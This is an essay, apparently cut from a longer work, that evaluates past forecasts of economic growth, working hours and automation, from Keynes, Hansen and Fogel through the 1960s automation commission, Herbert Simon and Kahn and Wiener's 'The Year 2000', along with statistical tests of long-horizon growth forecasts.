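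Between 1870 and 1930 wages rose and hours fell quickly, so the income effect must have been stronger than the substitution effect then. The later slowdown implies that the substitution effect caught up, but the theory alone can't explain why. The other explanations are attempts to identify the cause.

### New goods and status

Keynes foresaw rapid technical progress but wrote about it mainly as a way to produce existing goods with less labour. Becker and Rayo argue that he overlooked the new goods it would create, such as washing machines, televisions, computers and mobile phones, and that demand for medical care may have no limit. Consumption in Britain grew almost as fast as output, so people did not run out of things to buy. Leisure can also be expensive. Holt (2024), summarising Bibow's paper for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, mentions hobbies that cost more than the conversation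 and contemplation Keynes had in mind.

New goods are a good reason to doubt that needs can be satisfied, but a weaker explanation for why the growth of leisure slowed. Zilibotti reports that working hours fell fastest in the decades before 1930, when cars, radio, films and electric light were spreading. Household appliances later increased paid work in a different way, by reducing housework. By one estimate he cites, they raised women's participation in paid work by about 28 percentage points between 1900 and 1980.

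Keynes recognised the need to compete for status but then set it aside. Robert Frank, another contributor to Pecchi and Piga's collection, argues that Keynes defined this need too narrowly. People rarely buy things to feel superior, but they judge quality by comparison with what others have. A car that would have amazed everyone in 1935 seems ordinary now. Some goods are scarce by definition, since half of all children must attend schools in the bottom half. If parents bid up the price of houses near good schools, each family has to earn more just to keep its children in a school of the same rank.

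This casts doubt on Keynes's premise, because even needs as basic as a school or a decent meal are then partly relative. But Frank's evidence is everyday examples and the fall in American saving, neither of which measures how many extra hours people work. People also competed for status before 1930, while hours were falling, so the explanation works only if such competition has become stronger or now takes more money.

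### Inequality

We can infer little about a typical worker's income from an eightfold rise in average income. Stella estimates that 24 hours have been freed from each 40-hour week since 1973, but that the gains from 18 of them never reached ordinary Americans' pay. People whose pay has hardly risen can't easily afford to work less.

Richard Freeman, also in Pecchi and Piga's collection, argues that unequal pay also lengthens hours by making promotions worth more, so people work longer to win them. He reports that, among rich countries, hours are longer where inequality is greater, and that Americans work longer in occupations with more unequal pay. The comparison between occupations is the better evidence, because the more equal countries also have stronger unions and stronger legal limits on hours.

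Inequality only partly matches the timing of changes in working hours. British men's hours fell by just 1% between 1981 and 1991, when inequality rose sharply, but by 10% over the next 20 years, when it stayed high. In the United States, the fall in hours had already slowed soon after the Second World War, when, according to Bibow, growth was fairly equitable. Inequality may help explain why Americans have worked so much since the 1970s, but it can't explain the earlier slowdown.

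### Enjoyable work and saving for retirement

Many people like their jobs, or at least the company and sense of purpose. Freeman thinks many would choose to work more than 15 hours a week under almost any conditions, and he cites surveys in which unemployment affects unhappiness more than income does. These surveys show that people dislike having no job, as Keynes expected, but not that people with a 40-hour job would be unhappy with a 25-hour one. Enjoyment of work helps explain why people might not want a very short week more than it explains why they work any particular number of hours.

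Crafts adds that people have to pay for longer retirements. A British man aged 65 could expect to live another 11.4 years in 1931 and 18.3 in 2011, so by 2011 he needed about 1.6 times the savings to maintain the same yearly spending. Crafts gives the example of a man whose pension is two thirds of his final salary and who works half-time from 55 to 65. He loses five years' full pay, and his pension falls by a third of his full salary for every year he lives after 65. His total loss is about 8.8 years' pay at 1931 life expectancy and 11.0 at 2011 life expectancy. Crafts considers it plausible that this helps explain why men took so much of their extra leisure at the end of their lives, but did not measure its effect on hours.

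### Europe and the United States

It is hard to explain by technology or human nature alone why working hours in Europe and the United States diverged. In the mid-1970s people in Britain, Germany and France worked 5 to 10% more than Americans. By about 2000 they worked only 70 to 75% as much, according to figures that Zilibotti cites. Between 1970 and 2000 output per hour rose by 83% in France and by 38% in the United States, but the French took more of their gains as time off, and output per person grew faster in the United States.

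Americans and Europeans both had new goods to buy and long retirements to pay for, and economists disagree about why Europeans came to work fewer hours. Edward Prescott attributes the difference to European taxes on earnings, which reduce the reward for an extra hour of work, while Olivier Blanchard thinks Europeans chose a more even balance between income and leisure. Freeman emphasises unions, legal limits on hours and lower inequality. All of these could have contributed, and none follows from productivity growth. To forecast working hours, someone who had correctly predicted technology's effect on output would still have to predict taxes, labour law and people's preferences.

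## Forecasts of economic growth since 1938

In 1938, eight years after Keynes predicted a century of rising incomes, the American economist Alvin Hansen warned that rich economies might be stuck with high unemployment. Instead, the decades after the Second World War brought some of the fastest growth on record. Economists also failed to foresee the rise of East Asia, and some wrongly expected the Soviet Union and then Japan to overtake the United States. Although few of these forecasts came with probabilities, statistical tests on 150 years of data suggest that simple models can give a fair range for average growth 10 or 25 years ahead, but not 50.

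### Secular stagnation

Hansen presented his thesis in 1938 as president of the American Economic Association. He gave three reasons to expect "secular stagnation", meaning stagnation that outlasts any ordinary slump:

- The American frontier had closed.
- Rapid population growth had ended.
- New technology no longer required so much capital.

Settlement, new households and industries such as the railways had all given businesses a reason to invest. Without them, Hansen feared, people would save more than businesses wanted to invest, and total spending would be too low to employ everyone. He did not say when this would happen. The economic historian Robert Fogel looked back on the debate in a 2004 talk at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In *Reconsidering Expectations of Economic Growth after World War II*, Fogel (2005) writes that the issue was whether the United States would need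 high government spending to avoid permanent mass unemployment, not whether output would stop growing.

When the war ended, about 21 million soldiers and defence workers had to find new jobs in a labour market of about 60 million. The recession of 1945 lasted only eight months, and by 1953 unemployment was below 3%. Economists went on debating the secular stagnation thesis anyway. Fogel counted 65 articles on it from the 1940s in the journal archive JSTOR, 59 from the 1950s and 29 from the 1960s. Critics wrote about the idea too, so these counts measure interest in it, not belief.

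The fear of mass unemployment was plainly wrong, and the baby boom soon overturned Hansen's second reason. But his claim was about what would happen without higher government spending. American government spending stayed well above its pre-war share of the economy, so the post-war boom doesn't test that claim.

### Growth, food and population after 1945

Output per person in Western Europe grew by about 3.8% a year in the post-war "Golden Age", twice the long-run average of the leading economies. Economists later agreed on several causes, including freer trade, reconstruction and the chance to catch up with American technology. Fogel reports how many times total output multiplied from 1950 to 1999. The annual rates below are derived from his figures and include population growth.

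| Economy | GDP in 1999 (1950 = 1) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.2 | 2.4% |
| United States | 5.1 | 3.4% |
| France | 5.2 | 3.4% |
| Germany | 5.5 | 3.5% |
| India | 8.1 | 4.4% |
| Japan | 16.1 | 5.8% |
| China | 25.6 | 6.8% |
| South Korea | 38.9 | 7.8% |
| Taiwan | 46.8 | 8.2% |

Hardly anyone foresaw how much East Asia would grow. According to Fogel, economists into the 1970s could see that incomes there were rising, but many thought the growth was a fluke that couldn't last. Cultural explanations of poverty were popular at the time. In 1968, for example, the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal argued that India would struggle to sustain high growth because its culture promoted asceticism.

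Forecasts about food were also too pessimistic. Many people expected population to outgrow the food supply, but between 1961 and 2000 the world's population doubled while calories per person rose by 24%. In China, which was expected to starve, calories per person rose by 73%.

Demographers had a better theory but lost faith in it. They expected birth rates to follow death rates down after about 20 years, which would end the surge in population. By 1973 this hadn't happened in poor countries, and leading demographers began to say the theory had failed. Birth rates then fell quickly. Between 1970 and 2003 the number of children per woman fell from 4.8 to 1.7 in China and from 5.4 to 3.1 in India. The predicted fall came late, and nobody could have known in 1973 whether it would come at all.

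Fogel calls the post-war forecasts "uniformly too pessimistic", but his evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because he picked the forecasts he discussed and did not score a complete set. He does show that such pessimism predates the war. The economist Simon Kuznets used to tell his students that economists in 1850, and again at the end of the nineteenth century, had written that recent progress was too great to continue.

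### The Soviet Union and Japan

Forecasts that the United States would lose its lead erred in the opposite direction. Fogel recalls that economists in the 1960s and 1970s played a game of guessing when Soviet income per person would overtake American income. Their dates fell within the next quarter of a century. In the 1980s some of them made similar guesses about Japan, but neither country overtook the United States.

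These forecasts extended two countries' growth rates until one country's income caught up with the other's, so the predicted date is very sensitive to the gap between the rates. If a country with half its rival's income grows by 4% a year and the rival grows by 2%, it catches up in about 36 years. At 3% it takes about 71 years, and at 2% it never catches up. Poorer countries can often grow quickly for a while by copying existing technology, so a gap in growth rates measured during those years is likely to shrink as their incomes approach those of richer countries. Fogel attributes the mistaken forecasts about the Soviet Union to a false belief that its long-term growth rate was higher than America's.

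Economists failed to expect Japan's growth, and once that growth had become obvious, they overestimated how much more there would be.

### Forecasts for 2024, 2025 and 2030

Fogel made several forecasts of his own for dates that have now arrived or are close. In about 2000 he predicted that by 2025 China would be buying 45 million cars a year, as many as the whole world was buying when he made the forecast. He took the relationship between income and car purchases in the United States from 1910 to 1970 and applied it to Chinese growth of about 6% a year. By 2004 he thought the forecast might prove too low.

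The forecast was at least 50% too high. Buyers in China bought fewer than 30 million new vehicles in 2025, even counting trucks and buses. China's economy had grown faster than he assumed, at roughly 8% a year, so his method would have produced an even larger error with the right growth rate. His weak assumption was that Chinese households would buy cars as their incomes rose in the same way American households had, even though China's cities are far more crowded.

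He also guessed that economists meeting again in 2024 would "look back at how pessimistic we were in 2004". He was right about China but wrong about rich countries. American output per person grew by about 1.3% a year over those two decades, compared with the long-run average of 1.9% that he cited, and growth in Britain, France and Italy was slower still. The years just before the financial crisis were unusually good. The IMF (2019) found that global potential growth, the rate the world economy can sustain at full capacity and full employment, was about one percentage point lower in 2013–17 than a decade earlier. It partly blamed weak productivity growth. In 2013 the American economist Lawrence Summers revived Hansen's term to describe the slow recovery.

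This miss matters to anyone who wants to use past errors to correct forecasts. Fogel had studied a long run of pessimistic forecasts and concluded that his own generation was probably too pessimistic as well, but for the rich countries that correction was in the wrong direction.

His remaining forecast is that by 2030 the combined output of China and Southeast Asia, in which he included South Korea and Taiwan, will exceed that of the United States and the five largest European economies. After adjusting for price differences, as he did in his growth multiples, the two groups were already about level by 2025, but at market exchange rates the Asian group was still far behind. He added that American income per person would probably still be several times China's in 2030, which looks safe on either measure.

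### Testing statistical models

Economists rarely score their own long-range growth forecasts. Morikawa (2020), in *How often do economic forecasters get it right?*, examined ten-year forecasts that economists made for Japan in 2006 and 2007. He knew of no earlier study of the accuracy of academic economists' macroeconomic forecasts. Statistical models are easier to test, because a researcher can give a model only the data up to a past date and see what it would have forecast.

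Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, did this with six models and 136 series, most of which run from the 1870s to 2020. The series cover ten variables, including growth in output per person, inflation, interest rates and share returns, in 7 to 18 countries each. For growth in output per person, the test works like this:

1. Fit a model to the first 48 years of data, 1871 to 1918.
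2. Use it to calculate a 68% interval for average growth over the next 10, 25 and 50 years.
3. Check whether actual average growth fell inside each interval.
4. Move forward one year and repeat until the data run out.

This gives 93 forecasts for each country at a horizon of 10 years, 78 at 25 years and 53 at 50 years. If the model is well calibrated, about 68% of its intervals contain the outcome. Lunsford and West chose 68% over the more familiar 90% because outcomes outside a 90% interval are so rare that even 150 years of data contain too few for a good test.

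The six models differ mainly in how long good and bad spells last in them. The simplest treats each year's growth as an independent draw around a fixed average. Another, AR(1), carries part of each year's departure from the average over to the next year. A random walk has no average to return to, so its forecast is the latest value. The other three come from *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction* (Müller and Watson, 2016). They leave out yearly fluctuations and fit slow waves to the data. In a 48-year sample, these waves last between 12 and 96 years. One model assumes these slow movements return to a fixed average, another lets them wander like a random walk, and the third is a flexible version that weights the possibilities between those two.

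The table shows how often the 68% intervals contained the outcome for variables that tend to return to a stable average, such as growth and inflation. Each figure is the median across 184 sets of forecasts.

| Model | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent years | 50% | 42% | 27% |
| Slow waves, fixed average | 64% | 58% | 49% |
| AR(1) | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| Slow waves, flexible | 73% | 67% | 58% |
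| Slow waves, wandering | 77% | 86% | 92% |
| Random walk | 95% | 98% | 100% |

AR(1) and the flexible model did well at 10 and 25 years. For interest rates and other variables that drift for decades, the random walk worked best, with medians of 70% at 10 years and 72% at 25. No single model suited both kinds of variable, so a forecaster has to know which kind they are forecasting.

The median can also be near 68% when individual results are far above or below it. The middle half of the AR(1) results ranged from 61% to 80% at 10 years and from 28% to 80% at 50 years, so the 50-year intervals were badly wrong for many series.

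A forecaster can always capture more outcomes by widening the intervals. At 50 years, the random walk's intervals for the variables in the table were typically 24 times as wide as the simplest model's, which makes them useless. Lunsford and West therefore also scored each interval by adding its width to 6.25 times the distance by which the outcome missed it, so lower scores are better. For example, if an interval runs from 1% to 3% and growth turns out to be 3.5%, the score is 2 + 6.25 × 0.5, or about 5.1. At 10 and 25 years, AR(1) and the flexible model scored about as well as the simplest model, so their better calibration made up for their extra width.

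### Why 50 years is harder

The simplest model fails because it assumes that good and bad years cancel out. If growth typically varies by σ from year to year and the model has n years of data, the standard error of its forecast of average growth over h years is σ × √(1/h + 1/n). With σ at 4 percentage points and n at 48, the standard error falls from 1.4 points for a 10-year average to 0.8 points for a 50-year one. This decrease would be right if the underlying average never changed, but growth can stay above or below its old average for decades, as it did after 1945.

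The opposite assumption is that growth follows a random walk, in which every change is permanent. The standard error is then σ × √((h + 1)(2h + 1)/(6h)), where σ is now the typical change from one year to the next. That is about 2σ at 10 years and 4σ at 50. The truth lies somewhere between the two assumptions, and 48 years of data is too little to learn much about changes that take 50 years.

The evidence about 50-year forecasts is thin. The 53 forecasts for each country overlap heavily, and the 150 years of data leave room for at most two separate 50-year periods after the first 48 years. Adding countries provides limited extra evidence, because most of them went through the same wars and boom. The last 50-year forecast uses data up to 1970, so the test shows mainly that models fitted to data from before 1970 would have forecast the twentieth century badly. It can't show whether such models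 would do better or worse in the next 50 years.

Most of the 50-year forecast errors were underestimates, like those of the post-war pessimists. In their online appendix, Lunsford and West report that 43% of outcomes fell in the top fifth of the range AR(1) gave, and only 10% in the bottom fifth. However, these figures combine growth with inflation and the money supply, which also rose unusually fast after the war, so they are only weak evidence that the growth forecasts were biased.

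For growth in output per person alone, AR(1) intervals contained the outcome 70% of the time at 10 years, 72% at 25 and 58% at 50. For the flexible model, the share fell to 45% at 50 years. If outcomes were normally distributed around the forecast, the 50-year intervals should have been about a quarter wider for AR(1) and two thirds wider for the flexible model.

American growth has been unusually steady, so someone who judged long-range forecasting by the United States alone would be far too confident about other countries. Lunsford and West (2021), an earlier version of the study, found that the simplest model's intervals contained American growth 82% of the time at a 50-year horizon. In the later version, the median across all 17 countries was 43%.

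### Forecasts to 2100

Climate economists need growth forecasts for the whole century, because richer economies tend to emit more. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, estimated the uncertainty in such forecasts both with a survey of experts and with a statistical model of past growth. Their median forecast was that world output per person would grow about 2.03% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. They concluded that earlier climate studies had assumed far too little uncertainty.

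One standard deviation either side of the median gives a range of 0.93% to 3.13% a year. Over 90 years, the lower rate would make people 2.3 times as rich, the median about 6 times, and the higher rate 16 times. Keynes's range for a century was narrower, at 0.7 percentage points.

Preliminary results in the Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015) give separate estimates for 11 of the experts surveyed, based on five percentiles each supplied. Their central estimates ranged from 0.6% to 4.3% a year. At those rates, incomes in 2100 would be 1.7 or 44 times those of 2010. One expert's estimate had a standard deviation of only 0.17 points, and a 68% range that narrow would exclude the central estimates of six of the other ten. The combined answers had an average of 2.29% and a standard deviation of 1.15 points, a more sensible range than several of the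 experts gave individually.

Nobody can yet say whether even the combined range is wide enough. Lunsford and West note that Christensen and colleagues used Müller and Watson's models without evaluating the resulting ranges. The flexible model did poorly on growth at 50 years, which is a reason to widen a 90-year range.

A range for average growth also gives little information about when the growth happens. If output per person grows by 2% a year for 80 years and by 20% a year for ten, the average over the 90 years is 3.9%. Some modellers use this kind of tenfold acceleration to define transformative AI. Christensen and colleagues' figures imply about a 5% chance of an average at least that high if the distribution is roughly normal, but they give no separate probability for a decade of explosive growth.

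## The 1960s forecasts of automation, leisure and the year 2000

Models of economic growth ignore particular inventions, but in the 1960s, when American companies began installing computers in large numbers, several writers forecast what machines would be able to do and how this would change jobs, incomes and working hours. Most of these forecasts looked 10 to 40 years ahead, so their dates have passed. Machines did not become able to do every kind of human work, and neither mass unemployment nor an age of leisure arrived. Forecasts about computers and communications were much more accurate.

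### The Triple Revolution memorandum

In March 1964 a group of activists, professors and technologists sent President Lyndon Johnson an open memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", which meant linking computers to machines that regulate themselves. Many of the ideas came from the futurist Robert Theobald, who argued in *Cybernation and Human Rights* (1964) that cybernation was completely new and more than a continuation of the previous 150 years of industrial change.

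The memorandum's signatories thought that cybernated industry could produce almost unlimited goods with very few workers. But most people relied on jobs for their income, so as machines took the jobs, people would be unable to buy what the machines made. The signatories concluded that the government would have to provide an adequate income to everyone, employed or not. Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) agreed with this analysis and called the problem a paradox that capitalism could not resolve. The memorandum gave no firm date for the crisis, but a magazine article from the same year, reproduced by the advocacy group CESJ (2012), described it as imminent.

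The crisis did not come. The number of employed Americans rose from 69 million in 1964 to about 163 million in 2025, and the share of adults in work rose from 56% to about 60%. Unemployment has sometimes been much higher than in 1964, but it rose in recessions and fell afterwards.

The memorandum's concern about income has proved somewhat more justified. About 97% of American men aged 25 to 54 had a job or were looking for one in 1964, compared with about 89% in 2025. Pay also makes up a smaller share of business income now. Still, most working-age households live mainly on their earnings from work.

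### The automation commission

In August 1964 Congress created a commission to study automation and look ten years ahead. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr. of the computer maker IBM. Unemployment fell from 5.0% in August 1964 to 3.8% in February 1966, when the commission reported, according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and job loss the fears of 1964* (2014).

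In *Technology and the American Economy*, the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress (1966) rejected the idea that a glut of production would soon make paid work obsolete. It concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". Unemployment rises unless output growth at least matches the combined growth of output per hour and the labour force, minus any fall in hours per worker.

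Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by only 2.4% a year, and unemployment rose. The commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth would have prevented the rise. After 1960 output grew by just over 4.5% a year and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1%, even though firms kept automating. The commission concluded that too little spending in the economy, which the government could correct, had caused the earlier unemployment.

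Productivity figures also gave little support for a sudden break. If machines were about to replace most workers, output per hour should have been growing much faster than before. It had grown by 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% a year since 1947, though by only 2.5% outside farming. Daniel Moynihan, a former Labor Department official, recalled in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of the journal *Daedalus*, that government statisticians had pointed this out in 1961, when public alarm was high, and he thought they had known more than the alarmists.

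The commission published detailed projections for 1975 prepared by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The last column of the table gives the Bureau's later figures for what happened.

| | 1964 | Projected for 1975 | Actual 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees outside farming | 58.2 million | 75.9 million | about 77 million |
| Employees in manufacturing | 17.3 million | 19.7 million | about 18 million |
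| Government employees | 9.6 million | 14.8 million | about 15 million |
| White-collar share of all workers | 44% | 48% | about 50% |
| Unemployment | 5.2% | 3% (assumed) | 8.5% |

These are good results for an 11-year projection, especially since 1975 was a recession year. The number of jobs was close to the projection even though unemployment was far higher than assumed, because more people had joined the labour force than the Bureau expected. The commission's central claim, that public policy and not technology would be to blame if unemployment crept upward, is harder to test because almost no unemployment figure could have proved it wrong.

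The commission expected economy-wide productivity to keep growing by about 2.8% a year. Productivity growth slowed sharply in the 1970s, so even the commission had expected too much from technology. The commission was closer to the memorandum on remedies than on diagnosis, since it recommended a minimum income for families and public jobs for people who could not find other work.

### Why people stayed employed

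David Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) explains why automation has not reduced total employment. Most jobs combine several tasks, and a machine that does one of them can make a worker more valuable at the others. For example, the number of cash machines in the United States roughly quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, but banks employed slightly more tellers in 2010 than in 1980. Each branch needed fewer tellers, so branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Tellers also spent more of their time selling other services.

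Automation can still reduce employment in an industry if people don't want much more of what the industry makes. Farming employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000. But cheaper food left people with more money to spend on other things, such as health care and restaurant meals, and those industries hired more workers.

Many tasks were also hard to automate because people could not say exactly how they did them. Programmers could write rules for bookkeeping but not for recognising a face or calming an angry customer, so computers mainly replaced routine work, much of it in the middle of the pay scale. Autor reports that four groups of middle-skill occupations fell from 60% of American employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012. Automation changed which jobs people had and what those jobs paid, but it did not reduce the total number of jobs.

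This explanation depends on people remaining better than machines at some tasks that other people will pay for. A December 1966 review of the commission's report in The New York Review of Books described what could happen otherwise. America had about 20 million working horses in 1910, and their numbers had risen for as long as anyone had counted them, but then cars, trucks and tractors replaced them. More spending in the economy could not have saved their jobs, because machines did nearly all of a horse's work more cheaply. The reviewer thought the real issue was how technology would divide income between workers and the owners of machines.

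The horse example is a serious objection to using the success of the commission's forecast for 1975 as evidence about AGI. It did not undermine the forecast itself, because machines could then do only a small part of human work, but AGI by definition could do nearly all cognitive work. Modern AI also learns many skills from examples, so it no longer needs a programmer who can write down the rules.

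### Herbert Simon's two forecasts

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, made a very bold forecast about machines and a reassuring one about jobs. He wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* dates this to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, which would make it due in 1985. *This week in The History of AI* attributes it to *The New Science of Management Decision*, which Simon first published in 1960 and reprinted in the later book, so it would be due in 1980. Simon had been less specific in a 1957 lecture written with his colleague Allen Newell, predicting machines with the full range of the human mind in "a visible future" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020)).

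The forecast was wrong on either date. By 1985 computers could play good chess and give advice on a few narrow technical subjects, but they could not hold an ordinary conversation or tidy a room. "Any work" includes manual work, so Simon's standard is more demanding than most definitions of AGI. Machines still do not meet it in 2026, so he was at least 40 years too early.

Simon did not expect such machines to cause mass unemployment. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Simon (1966) argued that economic institutions, not technology, determine how many people have jobs. He pointed out that unemployment was below 4% after half a century of rapid technical change. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) traces Simon's view of the future workplace to the principle of comparative advantage, under which people and machines each do what they are relatively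 best at.

Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or make 10 deliveries in an hour, while a person can write one report or make one delivery. Each delivery the machine makes means 10 fewer reports, while each delivery a person makes means only one fewer, so it makes sense for people to deliver and machines to write. This comparative advantage can explain why people would still have work, but it doesn't guarantee them a living wage. If the machine costs $10 an hour to run and is freely available, it can make a delivery for $1, so nobody would pay a person more than $1 an hour to make deliveries.

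Simon was right that mass unemployment would not come in the following decades. But the machines he predicted did not come either, so nobody has yet tested whether people would keep their jobs alongside machines that can do any work.

He also forecast average incomes of $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006. The economist Robert Heilbroner, quoted in Technology Job Is No Excuse's *Automation Anxiety* (2013), described these as family incomes in 1966 dollars, based on growth of 3% a year, though doubling in 20 years requires 3.5%. Consumer prices rose about 3.4-fold between 1966 and 1986 and 6.2-fold between 1966 and 2006, so Simon's figures come to about $47,000 in 1986 dollars and $174,000 in 2006 dollars. The average American family received about $35,000 in 1986 and $77,000 in 2006. His 20-year forecast was about a third too high, and his 40-year forecast was more than twice the actual figure.

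Heilbroner expected demand to reach a ceiling as incomes doubled every 20 years. Simon replied that people would think of reasonable ways to spend the money. By 2006, several million American families had incomes above $174,000 and showed little sign of running out of things to buy.

### The hundred innovations of *The Year 2000*

The best-known forecasts of the decade are in *The Year 2000* (1967) by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, and his colleague Anthony Wiener. They listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century, then 33 years away. The list ranged from home computers and two-way pocket phones to undersea colonies and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

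Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast independently:

1. "Bingo", a remarkable prediction that had come true
2. "Okay", a good prediction that had come true
3. "Not Yet", something that might still happen
4. "Oops", simply wrong
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

He averaged the eight ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the 100 passed. In a later, larger study, the book's success rate was 37.5%. The four best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. Two of the four worst-rated were about human hibernation, and another was about using nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

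Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers Albright's method reasonable but finds the result hard to interpret. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were, so there is no baseline for judging whether 45% is good. Many forecasts were also vague, and the panel disagreed most about items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which almost any change might satisfy.

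Muehlhauser also notes that averaging ratings that only rank the answers is technically wrong, though he doubts that this changed the overall result much. It could change individual results. If seven experts chose "Okay" and one chose "What?", the average would be 2.4 and the forecast would fail. If four chose "Bingo" and four chose "Not Yet", the average would be exactly 2 and the forecast would pass, although half the panel thought it hadn't happened.

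Some of the innovations arrived after the deadline. Number 16 on the list was "relatively effective appetite and weight control", which drugs such as semaglutide began to provide on a large scale in the 2020s. Number 68 was recoverable boosters for economical space launches, and SpaceX first reused an orbital booster in 2017. Number 76 covered computers for translation, medical diagnosis and, "to some degree", general intellectual collaboration. This fairly describes the AI systems that came into wide use more than 20 years after the deadline.

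### Kahn and Wiener's confidence

Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. They did not give each innovation a probability. They may have expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen, or may only have considered that many of them quite likely.

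Muehlhauser favours the first reading because of a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so anything more likely than the whole second list must have had a probability above 83%. Their article in *Toward the Year 2000* supports him by saying that innovation in each of the 100 areas will "almost certainly occur". However, the heading above the list calls the innovations only "likely", and in the book Kahn and Wiener disclaim any attempt to predict particular aspects of the future.

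The forecasters were overconfident whether "great likelihood" meant 90% or 65%. If they gave each of the 100 innovations a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. At 65%, their score would be 0.29. Muehlhauser cites a review of studies in which untrained people who said they were 90% sure of their answers to fairly hard general knowledge questions were right 70 to 80% of the time.

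### Why the computing forecasts did better

Albright divided the innovations into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. He attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967. Computing equipment was steadily becoming more capable and less expensive, which let more people experiment with it, and their inventions increased demand and helped sustain the trends. If capability for a given price doubles every two years, it grows about 90,000-fold in 33 years. At that rate, even a large error about how much computing power a pocket phone needs would change its forecast arrival date by only a few years.

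This lesson is harder to use in advance, because other fields also had strong trends in the 1960s and many of those trends slowed. The economist John Kay (1998) discussed the Hudson Institute's forecasts in *The future is not what it used to be*, and argued that extrapolating the pace of change in materials, transport and drugs would have predicted far more progress than happened. He added that electronics was the only large field where extrapolation would have predicted too little. Some of the computing forecasts were also easier than they look, because large companies were already using computers widely in 1967.

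Kay adds that automated shops were technically possible by 1998 but that people didn't want them. A trend in capability was not enough to make forecasts like that one reliable, because the outcome also depended on demand.

Most of the computing forecasts were about cheaper and more widespread versions of things engineers already knew how to build, so their success does not show that machine intelligence was predictable. Simon knew as much about computers as anyone and could see the same hardware trends, but nobody in the 1960s knew how to build a machine that could do every kind of work humans do, or how much computing power it would need. AGI forecasts based on computing trends still have this weakness.

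### National income in 2000

Kahn and Wiener's economic forecasts are in 1965 dollars, so they need adjusting for inflation before they are compared with later figures. After that adjustment, their forecast of $3.6 trillion for American national product was too high. Time's *Can The Millennium Deliver?* reports that it was about $5 trillion too low because the article compares the forecast with a figure in the much less valuable dollars of the late 1990s.

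In their *Daedalus* article, Kahn and Wiener projected national product in 2000 from a 1965 figure of $692 billion. Their range ran from less than $1.5 trillion to nearly $4 trillion, with a best estimate of $3.6 trillion. Real output actually grew about 3.1-fold, to the equivalent of roughly $2.2 trillion. This was inside their range, but their best estimate was more than 60% too high. It implied growth of 4.8% a year, and the actual rate was 3.3%. They called the range one of "reasonable uncertainty" but gave no probability for it, so the fact that it contained the outcome is little evidence about their calibration.

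They did better on population. Continuing the existing trend would have given a world population of about 7.2 billion in 2000, but they expected growth to slow and forecast 6.4 billion. The actual figure was 6.1 billion.

### Working hours in 2000

Many writers in the 1960s expected technology to bring far more leisure. *The Elusive Leisure Society* (Veal, 2009) reviews this literature. It cites the British writer Michael Dower, who predicted a basic industrial week of 30 hours by 2000, and the physicist Dennis Gabor, who expected an "Age of Leisure" within a generation. Time's *The Futurists* reported an estimate that by 2000 even families in which nobody worked would have $30,000 to $40,000 a year in 1966 dollars. That is equivalent to $160,000 to $210,000 in 2000 dollars, and the median American family's income in 2000 was about $51,000.

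Most of these writers had reservations about leisure. Kahn warned that it could be "catastrophic" for Americans, who he thought would take a generation longer than Europeans to get used to it (New Zealand Press Association's *Year 2000*). Others were sceptical of the forecasts. In 1962 the political scientist Sebastian de Grazia pointed out that people had predicted more free time every half century since the industrial revolution, and argued that they had always been wrong.

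Kahn and Wiener had good data on working hours but chose not to follow the post-war trend. They put a full-time American worker's year at about 2,000 hours and calculated that extending the trend would give 1,700 to 1,900 by 2000. But they suggested that people would probably start to take more of their gains as leisure, and that hours might fall well below 1,500, or even below 1,000. One of their scenarios for a "leisure-oriented" society had 1,100 hours a year, with 147 working days and 218 days off.

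American workers, including part-timers, averaged about 1,830 hours in 2000, which is within the range the trend gave. The automation commission had also expected the slow decline to continue. At the rate it reported, 0.3 to 0.4% a year, the 1964 average of 1,999 hours would have fallen to about 1,760 by 2000.

Veal suggests that slower productivity growth may explain why the shorter hours Kahn and Wiener forecast never came. They seem to have assumed growth of 3% a year, which he calculates would have raised output per hour by 150% by 2000, but the actual increase was about 85%. Slower growth can explain only part of the error, because even with an 85% increase, Americans could have produced as much per worker as in the mid-1960s in about 1,080 hours a year, close to the leisure-oriented scenario. They took nearly all of the gain as income instead, as most people had since Keynes made his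 forecast.

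## Large collections of forecasts scored after the fact

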